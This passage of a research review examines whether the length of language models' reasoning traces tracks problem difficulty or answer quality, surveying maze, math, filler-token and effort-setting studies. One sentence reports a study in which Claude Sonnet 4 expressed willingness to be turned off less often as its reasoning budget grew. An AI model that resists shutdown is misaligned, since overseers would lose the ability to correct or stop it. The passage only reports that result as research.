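The relational problems are an exception. Among the models' answers to the same question, the right ones had longer traces than the wrong ones, just as people's right answers took longer. But each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so the result could easily change with more data. In all three tasks, the data contain only one attempt per model per question. The comparison is therefore between different models on the same question, and it can't show whether a single model's longer attempts at a question are worse than its shorter ones.

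Wang suggests that people and models differ in when they stop. In a standard model of rational thinking, another step is worthwhile if

E[V(s₊₁) − V(s)] > κ,

where V(s) is the expected value of giving the best answer available now, V(s₊₁) is the same value after one more step, and κ is the cost of that step. People who see no way forward can give up on a puzzle quickly, and their failures will then be short. A model may keep going for as long as it is unsure, which is also when it is most likely to fail. The rewards used in training could encourage this. DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero, for example, had no length penalty, so κ was close to zero. But DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning stage, also wrote more when it got relational problems wrong, so training for reasoning is unlikely to be the only cause.

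### Mazes with a known difficulty

Human response time is only a proxy for difficulty. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) instead used mazes whose difficulty they could calculate with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. At each step, A* takes, from the squares it has found so far, the one with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining, and adds that square's neighbours to its list. The number of these operations measures exactly how much work a maze takes for A*.

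The researchers trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares, all generated by Wilson's algorithm, along with the full record of A*'s operations. If the model imitated A* perfectly, the length of its traces would therefore exactly match each maze's difficulty. On 1,000 new mazes generated the same way, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its traces visibly followed the difficulty of the mazes.

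The relationship did not hold on other kinds of maze. In a maze style borrowed from an earlier study, trace length varied independently of difficulty. The most extreme failures came on grids with no walls, where the solver only has to move to the goal. The model solved 5 out of 100, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how much computation it needs.

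That conclusion is sound for the maze model but may be too strong for large reasoning models. The maze model learned only by imitation, and the fine-tuning experiment that Hu and Wang describe suggests that trace length matches difficulty less closely after imitation than after reinforcement learning. Large models have also seen a far wider range of problems. Still, the maze experiment shows that length can follow difficulty closely on familiar problems and be unrelated to it on unfamiliar ones. The traces look much the same to a reader in both cases, so a user who doesn't know what a model was trained on can't tell whether length reflects difficulty.

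Large models also have trouble matching the length of their reasoning to the work required when a task has several parts. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes an experiment with pairs of subtasks and a third task that combined them. If length matched the work required, the combined task should take about as many tokens as its two parts together. The researchers trained models on the solutions that came closest to this total. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the deviation from the expected total fell by 40.5%, and accuracy improved on six mathematics and science benchmarks.

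### Everyday explanations and invented words

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 compared token counts with human thinking time on new material and got different results. Arthur used abductive reasoning, choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The reader has to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The form of such a question doesn't show how hard it is, so a model can't have learned that a certain type of question calls for a long solution, as it might with syllogisms.

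Arthur tested 120 people on 160 of these items. Longer items took people longer to read, so he removed the effect of text length before comparing human times with token counts. The correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. They didn't change significantly when he kept only the items that both the people and the model got right, so token counts seem to rise with difficulty even among correct answers. However, DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20 when asked to think step by step, and DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 was not significantly higher.

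A single trace turned out to be a noisy measure. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of gpt-oss-20b on each item, the correlation between the model's token counts and human thinking time rose from 0.41 to 0.55. A user who sees one response has only the noisier measure.

Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, found no consistent relation between reasoning tokens and human difficulty. Their Italian participants saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, "enfi" or "mavinchi", seemed closer to it in meaning. In a second experiment, participants saw one invented word and chose between two real ones. People often disagreed, on average by the equivalent of a 71–29 split. The researchers compared the token counts of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini with people's response times and with how evenly their answers split.

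The models may not have been solving the same problem as the people. In the first experiment, neither reasoning model agreed with individual participants significantly more often than chance. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because people respond to fragments of a word that resemble other words, whereas a model receives the word already split into tokens, often at places that mean nothing to an Italian reader. If so, the two new studies are compatible, because traces would be longer on questions that are difficult for the model, and their length would match human times only where the same things make a question difficult for both.

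### Difficulty and quality

Whether trace length signals a question's difficulty or an answer's quality affects which answers are worth checking. Suppose someone receives 100 answers from a reasoning model on familiar kinds of problem and has time to check ten. They should start with the longest traces, which probably belong to the hardest questions. If they took length as a sign of careful work, they would check the shortest traces and accept the answers most in need of a check.

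Among models that attempted the same ARC puzzle, those that got it wrong tended to produce longer traces. It is natural to expect longer traces to mean better reasoning, because more time went with better results in people. The freelancers who spent longer on their cover letters did better work, and people who solved an ARC puzzle had usually spent longer on it than those who failed.

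## Longer and shorter answers to the same question

The ARC comparison was between different models. Studies that ask one model the same question repeatedly can show whether its longer attempts are worse than its shorter ones.

Long traces may be associated with wrong answers because the questions are hard, because models keep generating text when they are stuck, or because each additional step adds another chance of a mistake. Length itself does harm only in the third case. If the first two explain the whole correlation, shortening the traces would not improve the answers.

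Researchers comparing longer and shorter answers often use the word "overthinking", which suggests harm. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, by Chen, Xu and colleagues, uses it in a milder sense, for a model that keeps producing near-identical solutions to one question, with less and less benefit from the later ones. Such a model wastes tokens but may give the same answer it would have given earlier.

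### Accuracy by trace length

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* sorted DeepSeek-R1's answers into ten groups by length and did the same for three other models. R1-Distill is a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's traces, and QwQ and Qwen3 come from Alibaba's Qwen team. Each model wrote three traces for each of 150 problems from MATH-500, a standard set of competition mathematics problems. The table shows each group's accuracy, with its average length in words in parentheses.

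| Group | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-7B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 80.0% (141) | 84.4% (188) | 84.4% (538) | 93.3% (483) |
| 2 | 91.1% (192) | 71.1% (298) | 84.4% (709) | 100.0% (652) |
| 3 | 93.3% (246) | 91.1% (599) | 80.0% (835) | 88.9% (1,013) |
| 4 | 93.3% (322) | 84.4% (810) | 93.3% (972) | 77.8% (1,674) |
| 5 | 84.4% (403) | 86.7% (1,006) | 80.0% (1,173) | 75.6% (2,043) |
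| 6 | 84.4% (534) | 68.9% (1,265) | 73.3% (1,467) | 75.6% (2,412) |
| 7 | 84.4% (758) | 73.3% (1,570) | 75.6% (1,877) | 71.1% (2,901) |
| 8 | 80.0% (1,359) | 75.6% (2,146) | 66.7% (2,579) | 75.6% (3,887) |
| 9 | 62.2% (2,580) | 51.1% (3,147) | 66.7% (3,613) | 68.9% (4,961) |
| 10 (longest) | 44.4% (4,525) | 24.4% (4,727) | 73.3% (7,074) | 84.4% (8,898) |

Accuracy falls sharply in the longest traces of DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled version. It falls much less for QwQ and Qwen3, and both are more accurate in their longest group of traces than in the next longest, though Qwen3's longest group is still 15.6 points below its best. Each group contains only 45 traces, so one answer changes accuracy by 2.2 points, and ten-point gaps between neighbouring groups could easily be due to chance.

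The groups mix easy and hard problems, which MATH-500 grades from Level 1 to Level 5. In a separate calculation for DeepSeek-R1, the researchers kept only the traces no longer than the median for their level, and accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 79.8% for all traces. That rule keeps about half the traces, so the longer half must have been right about 72% of the time, a gap of nearly 16 points. If the levels are ignored, the five shorter groups in the table average 88.4% and the five longer ones 71.1%, a gap of about 17 points. Differences in level therefore explain very little of the decline. However, problems at the same level can still differ greatly in how hard they are for a particular model, so difficulty could still be the main cause.

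The limit on trace length is another possible cause. The researchers report a cap of 8,192 tokens per trace but don't say how they scored a trace that reached the cap before giving an answer. If they counted it as wrong, the cap lowered accuracy in the longest groups. This could have affected DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled version, whose longest groups average more than 4,500 words, because mathematical text usually takes well over one token per word. The cap can't have applied to every model as described, though. Qwen3's longest group averages 8,898 words, more than 8,192 tokens can hold, and QwQ's 7,074 words probably exceed the cap too. If those two models had room to finish and the other two didn't, the cap would explain some of the difference between the two pairs.

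The researchers' explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled version write at length when they have trouble with a problem, while QwQ and Qwen3 do so by default. The lengths partly fit this, since DeepSeek-R1's longest group averages 32 times as many words as its shortest, compared with 13 times for QwQ and 18 times for Qwen3. Higher accuracy on hard problems doesn't seem to explain much of Qwen3's result, because its overall accuracy was about 81%, compared with 80% for DeepSeek-R1 on the same problems.

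A further experiment supports the idea of habit. The researchers cut each correct trace short at successive points, made the model answer, and looked for the earliest point at which it was right. On MATH-500, QwQ and Qwen3 could still answer correctly without the last 91% of their steps on average, compared with 69% for DeepSeek-R1 and 61% for its distilled version. QwQ and Qwen3 therefore wrote much of their correct traces after they could already give the answer. The experiment did not test the models without any trace, so even the first step may have contributed nothing.

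Training can remove some of this surplus. *Correct, Concise and Complete* describes a reward that penalizes only the tokens a model writes after the first correct answer appears in its trace. Training with this reward made traces much shorter, and accuracy stayed high.

Other pooled comparisons have the same difficulty separating causes. In *Mat-Pref* (2026), which trained a model to answer questions about inorganic materials, wrong traces averaged 1,764 characters and right ones 1,712, a difference of 3%. The researchers couldn't tell whether shorter traces did better because the model was reasoning confidently or because the questions were easier. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small model to decide whether a document supports a claim. The model did best with medium-length explanations. With very short ones, it tended to accept claims that merely shared words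 with the document, and with very long ones, it tended to reject claims that the document supported. The researchers warn that length isn't the cause, since claims that require more evidence also need longer explanations.

### Repeated attempts at one question

*To Think or Not to Think* compared repeated answers to the same question from three sizes of Qwen3. It measured how many standard deviations each trace's length was from the average length of the correct answers to that question. Length mattered on questions that a model got right between 25% and 75% of the time. On those questions, accuracy peaked near that average or slightly below it, and fell for much shorter and much longer traces.

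Some of that peak may come from the method. Suppose a model answers a question correctly only three times. Those three traces determine the average and the spread, so none of them can be far from the average relative to the spread, whereas the wrong traces can be any length. Correct answers would then cluster in the middle even if length were unrelated to accuracy. The effect shrinks as the number of correct answers grows.

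Even a real decline among the longest answers wouldn't show whether the extra text caused the model's mistakes or came after them. To address this, Wang and Reid paired answers that shared the same plan.

The researchers asked 25 models the same questions many times, using random sampling to vary the answers. They then paired traces in which one model answered the same question by the same method, with the longer trace at least 1.5 times the length of the shorter. For example, two traces that solve a geometry problem with coordinates might form a pair, but neither would be paired with one that uses similar triangles. The models wrote all of the traces themselves, so the comparison includes no artificial text.

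A language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, read the traces with the numbers masked and judged whether their plans matched. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, a program first checked that both traces performed the same operations in the same arrangement. That check was not useful for the more symbolic problems of MATH-500, so the result there depended on the language model alone. Wang and Reid therefore had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, repeat the task on 6,065 MATH-500 pairs.

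For each group of models they calculated

Δ = accuracy of the longer traces − accuracy of the shorter traces.

A pair affects the difference only when exactly one of its answers is right. Opus judged every such pair and a sample of the others. The table gives Δ on MATH-500 in percentage points.

| Models | Δ with the first judge | Δ with Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
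| DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 | −2.4 |

For the independently trained reasoning models, the confidence interval with the first judge runs from −1.0 to 0.0, so a large effect in either direction is very unlikely for pairs of this kind.

Longer answers did help in a few cases. DeepSeek's distilled models gained about two points on MATH-500, and one of them gained 4.6 points on GSM8K. Models that other groups trained from the same starting point on the same teacher's traces gained nothing, so Wang and Reid attribute the effect to a peculiarity of DeepSeek's released versions. Two models that were not reasoning at length by default also gained on GSM8K. Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points, and a very small Qwen3 model with its reasoning turned off gained 4.6.

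The near-zero Δ can't be directly compared with the raw correlation of −0.252, although Wang and Reid present it as the disappearance of that correlation. The correlation comes from a single model, Qwen3-4B, while Δ is a difference in accuracy across thirteen models. Wang and Reid also don't say how much of the raw correlation came from differences between questions, so readers can't calculate how much of the correlation the plan explains.

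Matching traces by plan also excludes some of the most informative failures. A model that abandons its approach halfway and starts again usually produces a long trace, which won't match a short one that followed a single approach to the end. The study therefore shows only that a model's long and short attempts at a question are about equally reliable when they take the same approach. A user who has only one answer can't check whether that condition holds.

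Strict matching could also have pushed Δ toward zero, because a strict judge is more likely to reject a pair in which one trace has gone wrong. All three differences were further from zero with Opus, the more lenient judge, but they were still small. Strict matching would therefore change the size of the effects but not the overall conclusion.

### Do errors pile up?

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, suggested that one reason long traces fail may be that errors accumulate, but they did not test this. They gave ten reasoning models 200 proof problems and compared trace length with accuracy for the four whose traces were public. These four models often did worse in the areas of mathematics where they wrote more. But areas such as geometry and algebra also differ in difficulty, which could explain the pattern.

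If each step in a trace is correct with probability q, and one mistake makes the answer wrong, a trace of n steps is right with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.99, this probability is about 61% for 50 steps and 13% for 200. Reasoning models can find and correct their own mistakes, so their accuracy should fall more slowly than this.

Judging by Wang and Reid's pairs, extra words don't carry a constant risk of a mistake that makes the answer wrong. If they did, and a model got 80% of its shorter traces right, traces 1.5 times as long would be right 0.8^1.5, or about 72%, of the time. That would be a drop of eight points, but the actual drop was half a point.

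Extra calculations might still make an answer more likely to be wrong, even if extra wording does not. Comparing two traces with the same plan can't test this, because they contain roughly the same essential calculations. That would require comparing approaches that need different numbers of calculations, such as 50 and 200.

### Checking and restating

Wang and Reid also examined what the longer traces contained that the shorter ones didn't. For example, if two traces both solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by factoring and reach 2 and 3, the longer one might explain the factoring again in different words, or it might check 2 and 3 by putting them back into the equation. A language model labelled the extra text in each pair without being shown which answers were right.

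Checking was more common in pairs where only the longer trace was right than in pairs where only the shorter one was, both for DeepSeek's distilled models and for the independently trained ones. Substituting an answer back into the problem showed the same pattern in the distilled models. Restating and elaborating were no more common where the longer trace was right. A second labeller agreed on these points, and two analyses that used only word frequencies gave results in the same direction.

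This is still a correlation. A check can catch a mistake, but a model may also be more likely to write out a check when it has a result that works. The correlation does help explain why length is such a poor guide, since two traces can have the same number of additional tokens even if those tokens are repetition in one and a test of the answer in the other.

### Rewritten traces, hidden numbers and filler

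To control the content more tightly, Wang and Reid ran a second experiment in which they supplied the reasoning themselves. They took traces from four models and had a language model rewrite each one in a concise and a verbose form with the same calculations. In one problem, a boy has 6 toys, buys 8 more, gives away 5 and doubles the rest. The concise version is three lines of arithmetic. The verbose version explains in full sentences that he starts with six toys, buys eight more, and so on.

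They then replaced the numbers in the rewritten trace with placeholders, showed a model the question and the trace, and asked for the answer straight away. Because the numbers were hidden, the model couldn't simply copy the result.

When a language model had confirmed that the two versions were equivalent, the verbose versions usually gained 1 to 4 percentage points, and many of these gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Wang and Reid also used an automatic check based on a diagram of the calculations, and the gains estimated with it were three to four times as large. That check tended to reject verbose rewrites, while the language model tended to accept them, so the size of the gain depends partly on which rewrites the researchers kept.

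Of the 32 combinations of eight benchmarks and four models, 25 showed a gain by at least one method. This is a lenient criterion, because 20 of the combinations had results from both methods. Of those 20, 12 showed a gain by both. Results also varied widely by task. The verbose version raised one model's score by 27.6 points on joining letters from several words, and lowered another's by 20.6 points on tracking coin flips.

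A harsher version of the test masked every number in the traces and made the typical gain 3.24 times as large. For Qwen3-4B on one set of word problems, the gain rose from 0.5 points to 22.6. The verbose traces helped because they retained more information. Without its numbers, the concise trace about the toys is little more than placeholders and arithmetic signs, but a model can still learn from the verbose one that the boy bought some toys, gave some away and doubled what was left. Wang and Reid describe the masking as a stress test, since no model would normally reason from such text.

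The most direct test of length compared three kinds of reasoning trace made from correct solutions to GSM8K problems: concise traces of about 19 words, the same traces padded to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning, and fuller traces of about 139 words. Across six models, padding changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points compared with the concise traces alone. Replacing the filler with real reasoning of similar length raised accuracy in every model, by 2.1 to 24.7 points.

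Two related tests also suggest that content matters more than length. Cutting a model's own traces from 300 words to about 27, while keeping the essential steps, caused no detectable loss across 300 questions. Replacing one correct step with an incorrect one lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 20 points. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, the longest version of the explanations lowered the accuracy of two of the four models by about four points.

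In all of these tests, the models read reasoning supplied by someone else and answered immediately. In a pilot study, all 335 verbose rewrites differed from what the model would have written, starting at the first token. The results show that padding is nearly useless to a model that reads it, but they are weaker evidence about what happens while a model writes its own long trace.

### Failed attempts that run on

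Each kind of comparison can exclude different explanations for the link between long traces and wrong answers.

| Comparison | Harder questions | Failed attempts that run on | Errors that pile up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces grouped by length across all questions | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Repeated attempts at one question | Excluded | Possible | Possible |
| Repeated attempts with the same plan | Excluded | Mostly excluded | Excluded for extra words, possible for extra calculations |
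| The same supplied trace with and without filler | Excluded | Excluded | Not tested, because the model didn't write the text |

Failed attempts are the most likely reason for a decline within one question, because the decline largely disappears when the comparison leaves out changes of approach. This argument is partly by elimination, but measures of abandoned steps, such as Feng and colleagues' failed-step fraction, provide more direct evidence.

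*How Much Thinking is Enough?* offers a mathematical reason for models to keep generating text. It assumes that solving a problem takes K successful steps, that each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and that a correct answer earns the same reward whatever its length. It claims to prove that, under these assumptions, no strategy with a finite average length is optimal. The proof fails if the model can tell when it has finished, because it can then keep working until it has K successes and stop. This strategy always succeeds and takes K/p attempts on average, or six if K is 3 and p is one half.

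The claim does hold if the model can't tell whether its steps have succeeded, because the problem may still be unsolved whenever the model stops. This supports Han-yu Wang's suggestion that rewards without a length penalty encourage models to keep going when they are unsure.

Adding a length penalty doesn't necessarily cure this. In *To Think or Not to Think*, researchers trained Qwen3 models with the reward

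r = y − L/L_max,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length of the trace, and L_max is the maximum length allowed. The smallest model's traces became shorter at every level of difficulty. Its accuracy improved on many questions that it had previously got right between a quarter and half of the time. Shorter traces may not have caused that improvement, since the reward also paid for right answers and the model had simply had more practice.

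With a larger model, Qwen3-4B, the penalty shortened traces only at first. As training continued, the average trace began to grow again, mainly because wrong answers were getting longer. The researchers suspect that the penalty had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, so that it produced incoherent text on more and more questions. When they rewarded length instead, traces grew as intended but became more repetitive in the later stages of training.

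They then let the reward vary by question. During training, the model answered each question several times, and the researchers compared the longer half of the answers with the shorter half. They rewarded length if the longer half was more accurate, penalized it if the shorter half was, and ignored it if they were equal. This raised accuracy on one mathematics competition by up to 4 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B's traces were on average 37% shorter than before training.

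## Raising the effort setting

When a model sets the length of its own reasoning traces, a long trace may result from a failing attempt. Researchers can rule out this explanation by setting the amount of reasoning themselves.

### Making a model continue

The most direct way to lengthen a trace is to keep the model from ending it. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. Whenever the model was about to end its trace, their software added "Wait" instead, so the model kept reasoning. The software could also cut a trace short, and they called both kinds of control "budget forcing". Adding "Wait" raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, which is only two more correct answers on the 30-problem exam.

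*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that most of the apparent benefit of longer traces came from comparing them with traces that had been cut short, which lowers accuracy. Adding "Wait" helped in some cases and hurt in others. On most problems the model repeated its earlier answer, and on some it switched back and forth between answers.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, repeatedly adding "Wait" to their reasoning to make it longer. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. The other tests showed the same rise and fall. If the test had stopped at 1,100 tokens, its results would have suggested that more reasoning helps.

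They suggest that longer reasoning makes a model's answers more random, and that even the early gain is an illusion. In their mathematical illustration, possible answers lie along a line. The model's answers form one bell curve and the reward for each answer forms another. If d is the distance between the centres of the curves and S is the sum of their variances, the average reward is

(1/√(2πS)) · exp(−d²/2S).

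This rises until S = d² and then falls. So if a model's answers cluster away from the right answer, spreading them out helps at first because some land near it. Ghosal and colleagues also measured one model's answers and found that they became more varied as the "Waits" accumulated.

The explanation fits the later decline better than the early gain. Answers to mathematics problems don't lie along such a line, because a near miss is still wrong. If a model is already right 82% of the time, answering at random would also lose far more correct answers than it gained.

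A further test compared two ways of using a budget of 16,000 tokens. Taking a majority vote over several independent traces gave up to 22% higher accuracy than generating one extended trace, so the total number of tokens doesn't by itself determine accuracy.

### Questions on which more reasoning hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason longer, a pattern known as inverse scaling. They wrote simple counting questions that contained irrelevant mathematics or code, asked models to predict students' grades from details of their daily lives, and took logic puzzles with dozens of clues from an existing benchmark. They also gave the models multiple-choice questions about AI safety.

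In one counting question, you have a board game and a video game, and the task is to work out how many games you have. The question also includes a 13% probability that the games are imported, a 61% probability that they came from certain friends, and a friend's opinion that you are very unlikely to have more than 38 games and that the number is probably divisible by 2. Without a reasoning trace, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it returned to 2 more than once but kept trying to use the percentages, and finally multiplied 13 by 2 to get 26. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls this harmful overthinking, as opposed to overthinking that is merely wasteful.

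Raising the reasoning budget lowered Opus 4's accuracy on questions with mathematical distractors from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. OpenAI's o3 stayed much more stable. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractors, but only when the researchers set no budget and compared five answers to each question in order of length. Raising R1's budget did not produce the same drop. The R1 result is therefore a correlation between length and accuracy across repeated attempts, whereas the Opus 4 result shows that asking for more reasoning made the answers worse.

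The grade predictions show that this can happen without misleading wording. Hours of study had a correlation of 0.73 with students' actual grades, but Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress as its reasoning budget grew. For one student whose actual grade was 7.3, it predicted 7.2 without a reasoning trace, 6.7 with a small budget and 5 with a large one. The longer trace focused on the student's nine hours of physical activity a day. When the researchers included other students' records and grades in the prompt, most models stopped getting worse as their budgets grew.

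On the safety questions, most models' answers barely changed with the reasoning budget. One exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which expressed willingness to be turned off in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with a lot.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to make longer reasoning fail, so the results don't show how often longer reasoning fails in ordinary use. Accuracy did not fall as reasoning got longer on four sets of school arithmetic problems. Distractors about unrelated subjects such as philosophy had almost no effect on the counting questions.

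*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the comparison of shorter and longer answers on four other benchmarks. Longer answers did worse on two and better on the other two. When the researchers added misleading material to the prompts, longer answers did worse on all four. As with DeepSeek-R1, the models chose the lengths themselves, so the misleading material could have caused both the length and the errors.

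### Accuracy and tokens at each level

Most users raise effort through the provider's setting. Wani and colleagues compared settings by dividing the percentage-point change in accuracy by the factor by which generated tokens increased. The factors in the table are calculated from their scores and are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Model and change of setting | Benchmark | Tokens multiplied by | Change in accuracy (points) |
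|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high to xhigh | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 1.7 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5, high to xhigh | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 1.7 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 5.9 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 2.3 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 3.3 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | GPQA Diamond | 2.7 | −1.7 |
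| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | Humanity's Last Exam | 1.6 | +2.4 |

The gains are small for the number of tokens used, but the two declines are weak evidence that maximum effort does harm. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a 1.7-point fall is only three or four questions.

These increases are all near the top of the range, and the first increases can matter much more. Moving GPT-5.2 from no reasoning to medium effort scored 8.0 on this efficiency measure for AIME 2025 but only 1.3 for MMLU-Pro. Wani and colleagues attribute such differences to the kind of task. Each step of a mathematics problem depends on earlier ones, whereas a model that doesn't know a fact can't recover it by writing more.

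The benefit also depends heavily on the model. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (Ekekezie, 2026) tested six models on disputes about the word "previous". In one, a patient has moved from 15 mg of a drug to 20 mg, and an AI assistant proposes 25 mg. The assistant must also name the previous dose, which the patient would return to if 25 mg caused problems. The right answer is 20 mg, but the "Previous Dose" field in the patient's record contains 15 mg. The tested model reads the assistant's answer and another system's criticism of it, then decides whether the criticism is correct.

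Ekekezie averaged accuracy on valid and invalid criticisms, so a model that guessed would score 0.5. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 without reasoning and 0.942 at its highest setting. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.965 at low effort, for about 5% of the cost of GPT-5.2's best result, and 0.941 at high effort. Raising GPT-5.2's setting was clearly worthwhile, but a customer who took higher effort or cost as a sign of accuracy would have chosen the less accurate model. The test has only ten underlying scenarios, so these scores may not carry over to other material.

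The most recent figures come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 sets, each with four slightly different versions of one question. The last column of the table gives the average chance that a model answers all four versions in a set correctly four times each. Each cell compares low effort with the highest level tested.

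| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Right on one try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 → 204 | 94.9% → 97.8% | 74.3% → 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 → 9,852 | 96.9% → 96.8% | 86.8% → 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 → 6,616 | 90.9% → 95.6% | 63.1% → 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 125 → 2,951 | 91.0% → 93.4% | 65.5% → 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 → 6,340 | 79.3% → 91.7% | 35.3% → 67.6% |

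Higher effort mostly made models more consistent. At low effort, they could nearly always answer at least one version of a question, but they made occasional mistakes that more reasoning prevented. Gemini 4 Neon was the exception, using over twelve times as many tokens at its highest setting without improving. A little reasoning can also produce most of the improvement. Gemini 3.6 Flash was right all 16 times on 8.0% of the question sets with no reasoning tokens and on 44.7% at high effort. Low effort achieved 78% of that gain.

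Extra reasoning helped far more with text and symbols than with pictures. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon was right all 16 times on 55.1% of the mathematical and algorithmic question sets, and high effort raised this to 97.5%. On visual questions, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam rising from them, it improved only from 66.8% to 69.9%. One likely reason is that a model can use extra reasoning to rework what it has taken from an image, but not to recover a detail it missed. Across the 18 main models, visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers.

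Kelly and colleagues warn against comparing token counts between providers. But even among Google's models, more tokens did not go with better results. Gemini 4 Hydrogen averaged 13,775 tokens at its highest setting and got 92.5% right on one try, while Carbon averaged about half as many tokens and got 95.6% right.

### Reasoning better or stopping sooner

Lower effort can score higher when tokens are tightly limited. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) gave a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 a ready-made trace stating that it had finished thinking, so the model wrote its solution directly. With a limit of 700 tokens, it scored 51.3 on a mathematics competition, compared with 28.9 when it reasoned as usual. With about 3,500 tokens, the usual method generally did better on a single try. The 700-token limit may have cut off the usual reasoning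 before it reached an answer.

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) separated these possibilities by comparing traces at the same token count. They ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on a question at low or medium effort and counted the tokens in the finished trace. They then cut a high-effort trace for the same question at that count and made the model choose an answer. For example, if the low-effort trace finished after 400 tokens, they compared its answer with the one the model gave when they cut the high-effort trace at 400 tokens.

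The lower setting was ahead in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 points. At the point of comparison, the lower-effort model had finished, while the high-effort model was often still working, so the gap does not by itself show that lower effort makes each token more useful.

Carlon and colleagues therefore also stopped every trace at 512 tokens and grouped the pairs by which of the two had finished. Most of the lower setting's lead, 3.4 to 15.8 points, came from pairs in which only the lower-effort trace had finished. Pairs in which neither had finished contributed −1.0 to +3.2 points, and none of the accuracy differences in that group was clearly distinguishable from zero. The setting mainly changed when the model stopped and had much less effect on how far it had got after 512 tokens. High effort could still give more accurate answers when the model had time to finish.

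When the lower-effort model stopped sooner and was wrong, it was also often extremely confident, a drawback that accuracy alone doesn't measure. In 21% to 36% of the finished lower-effort cases, the model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% of high-effort traces cut at the same point.

Carlon and colleagues instead used the prompt to tell another model, Qwen3-14B, to be concise and keep within a stated number of tokens. This shortened its traces by 12% to 17%, but the stated number had little effect on their length. Raising it from 512 to 16,384 increased the median trace on GPQA Diamond only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. The instruction did not consistently improve accuracy at the same point in the trace.

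A different instruction, to reason concisely and produce a usable answer early, did improve the reasoning itself. On MMLU-Pro, it raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%, and accuracy still rose by 2.7 points among pairs in which neither trace was finished. The median trace length also fell, from 1,083 tokens to 679.

To check whether the content of a trace mattered, the researchers replaced some traces with equally long ones about other questions. Accuracy fell by about 18 points in both models, so most of the original traces' benefit came from their content.

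### Filler tokens

Filler tokens, such as dots, can still help in some cases, even though they carry no information about the problem. The model performs a full set of calculations for each one, and later tokens can draw on the results. But dots can't record an intermediate answer in writing, so they are better suited to calculations the model can do in parallel than to a long chain of steps.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small models could learn to use rows of dots to solve artificial number problems that they couldn't solve by answering immediately. But the skill was hard to teach. When the researchers trained models on a mixture of dots and step-by-step solutions tailored to each problem, the dots did not help with the longer problems. On shorter ones, a model with over 95% accuracy still scored 93.0% when given only a tenth of the dots, so it had made little use of them.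 An online report from 2023 had already found that existing language models mostly gained nothing from filler.

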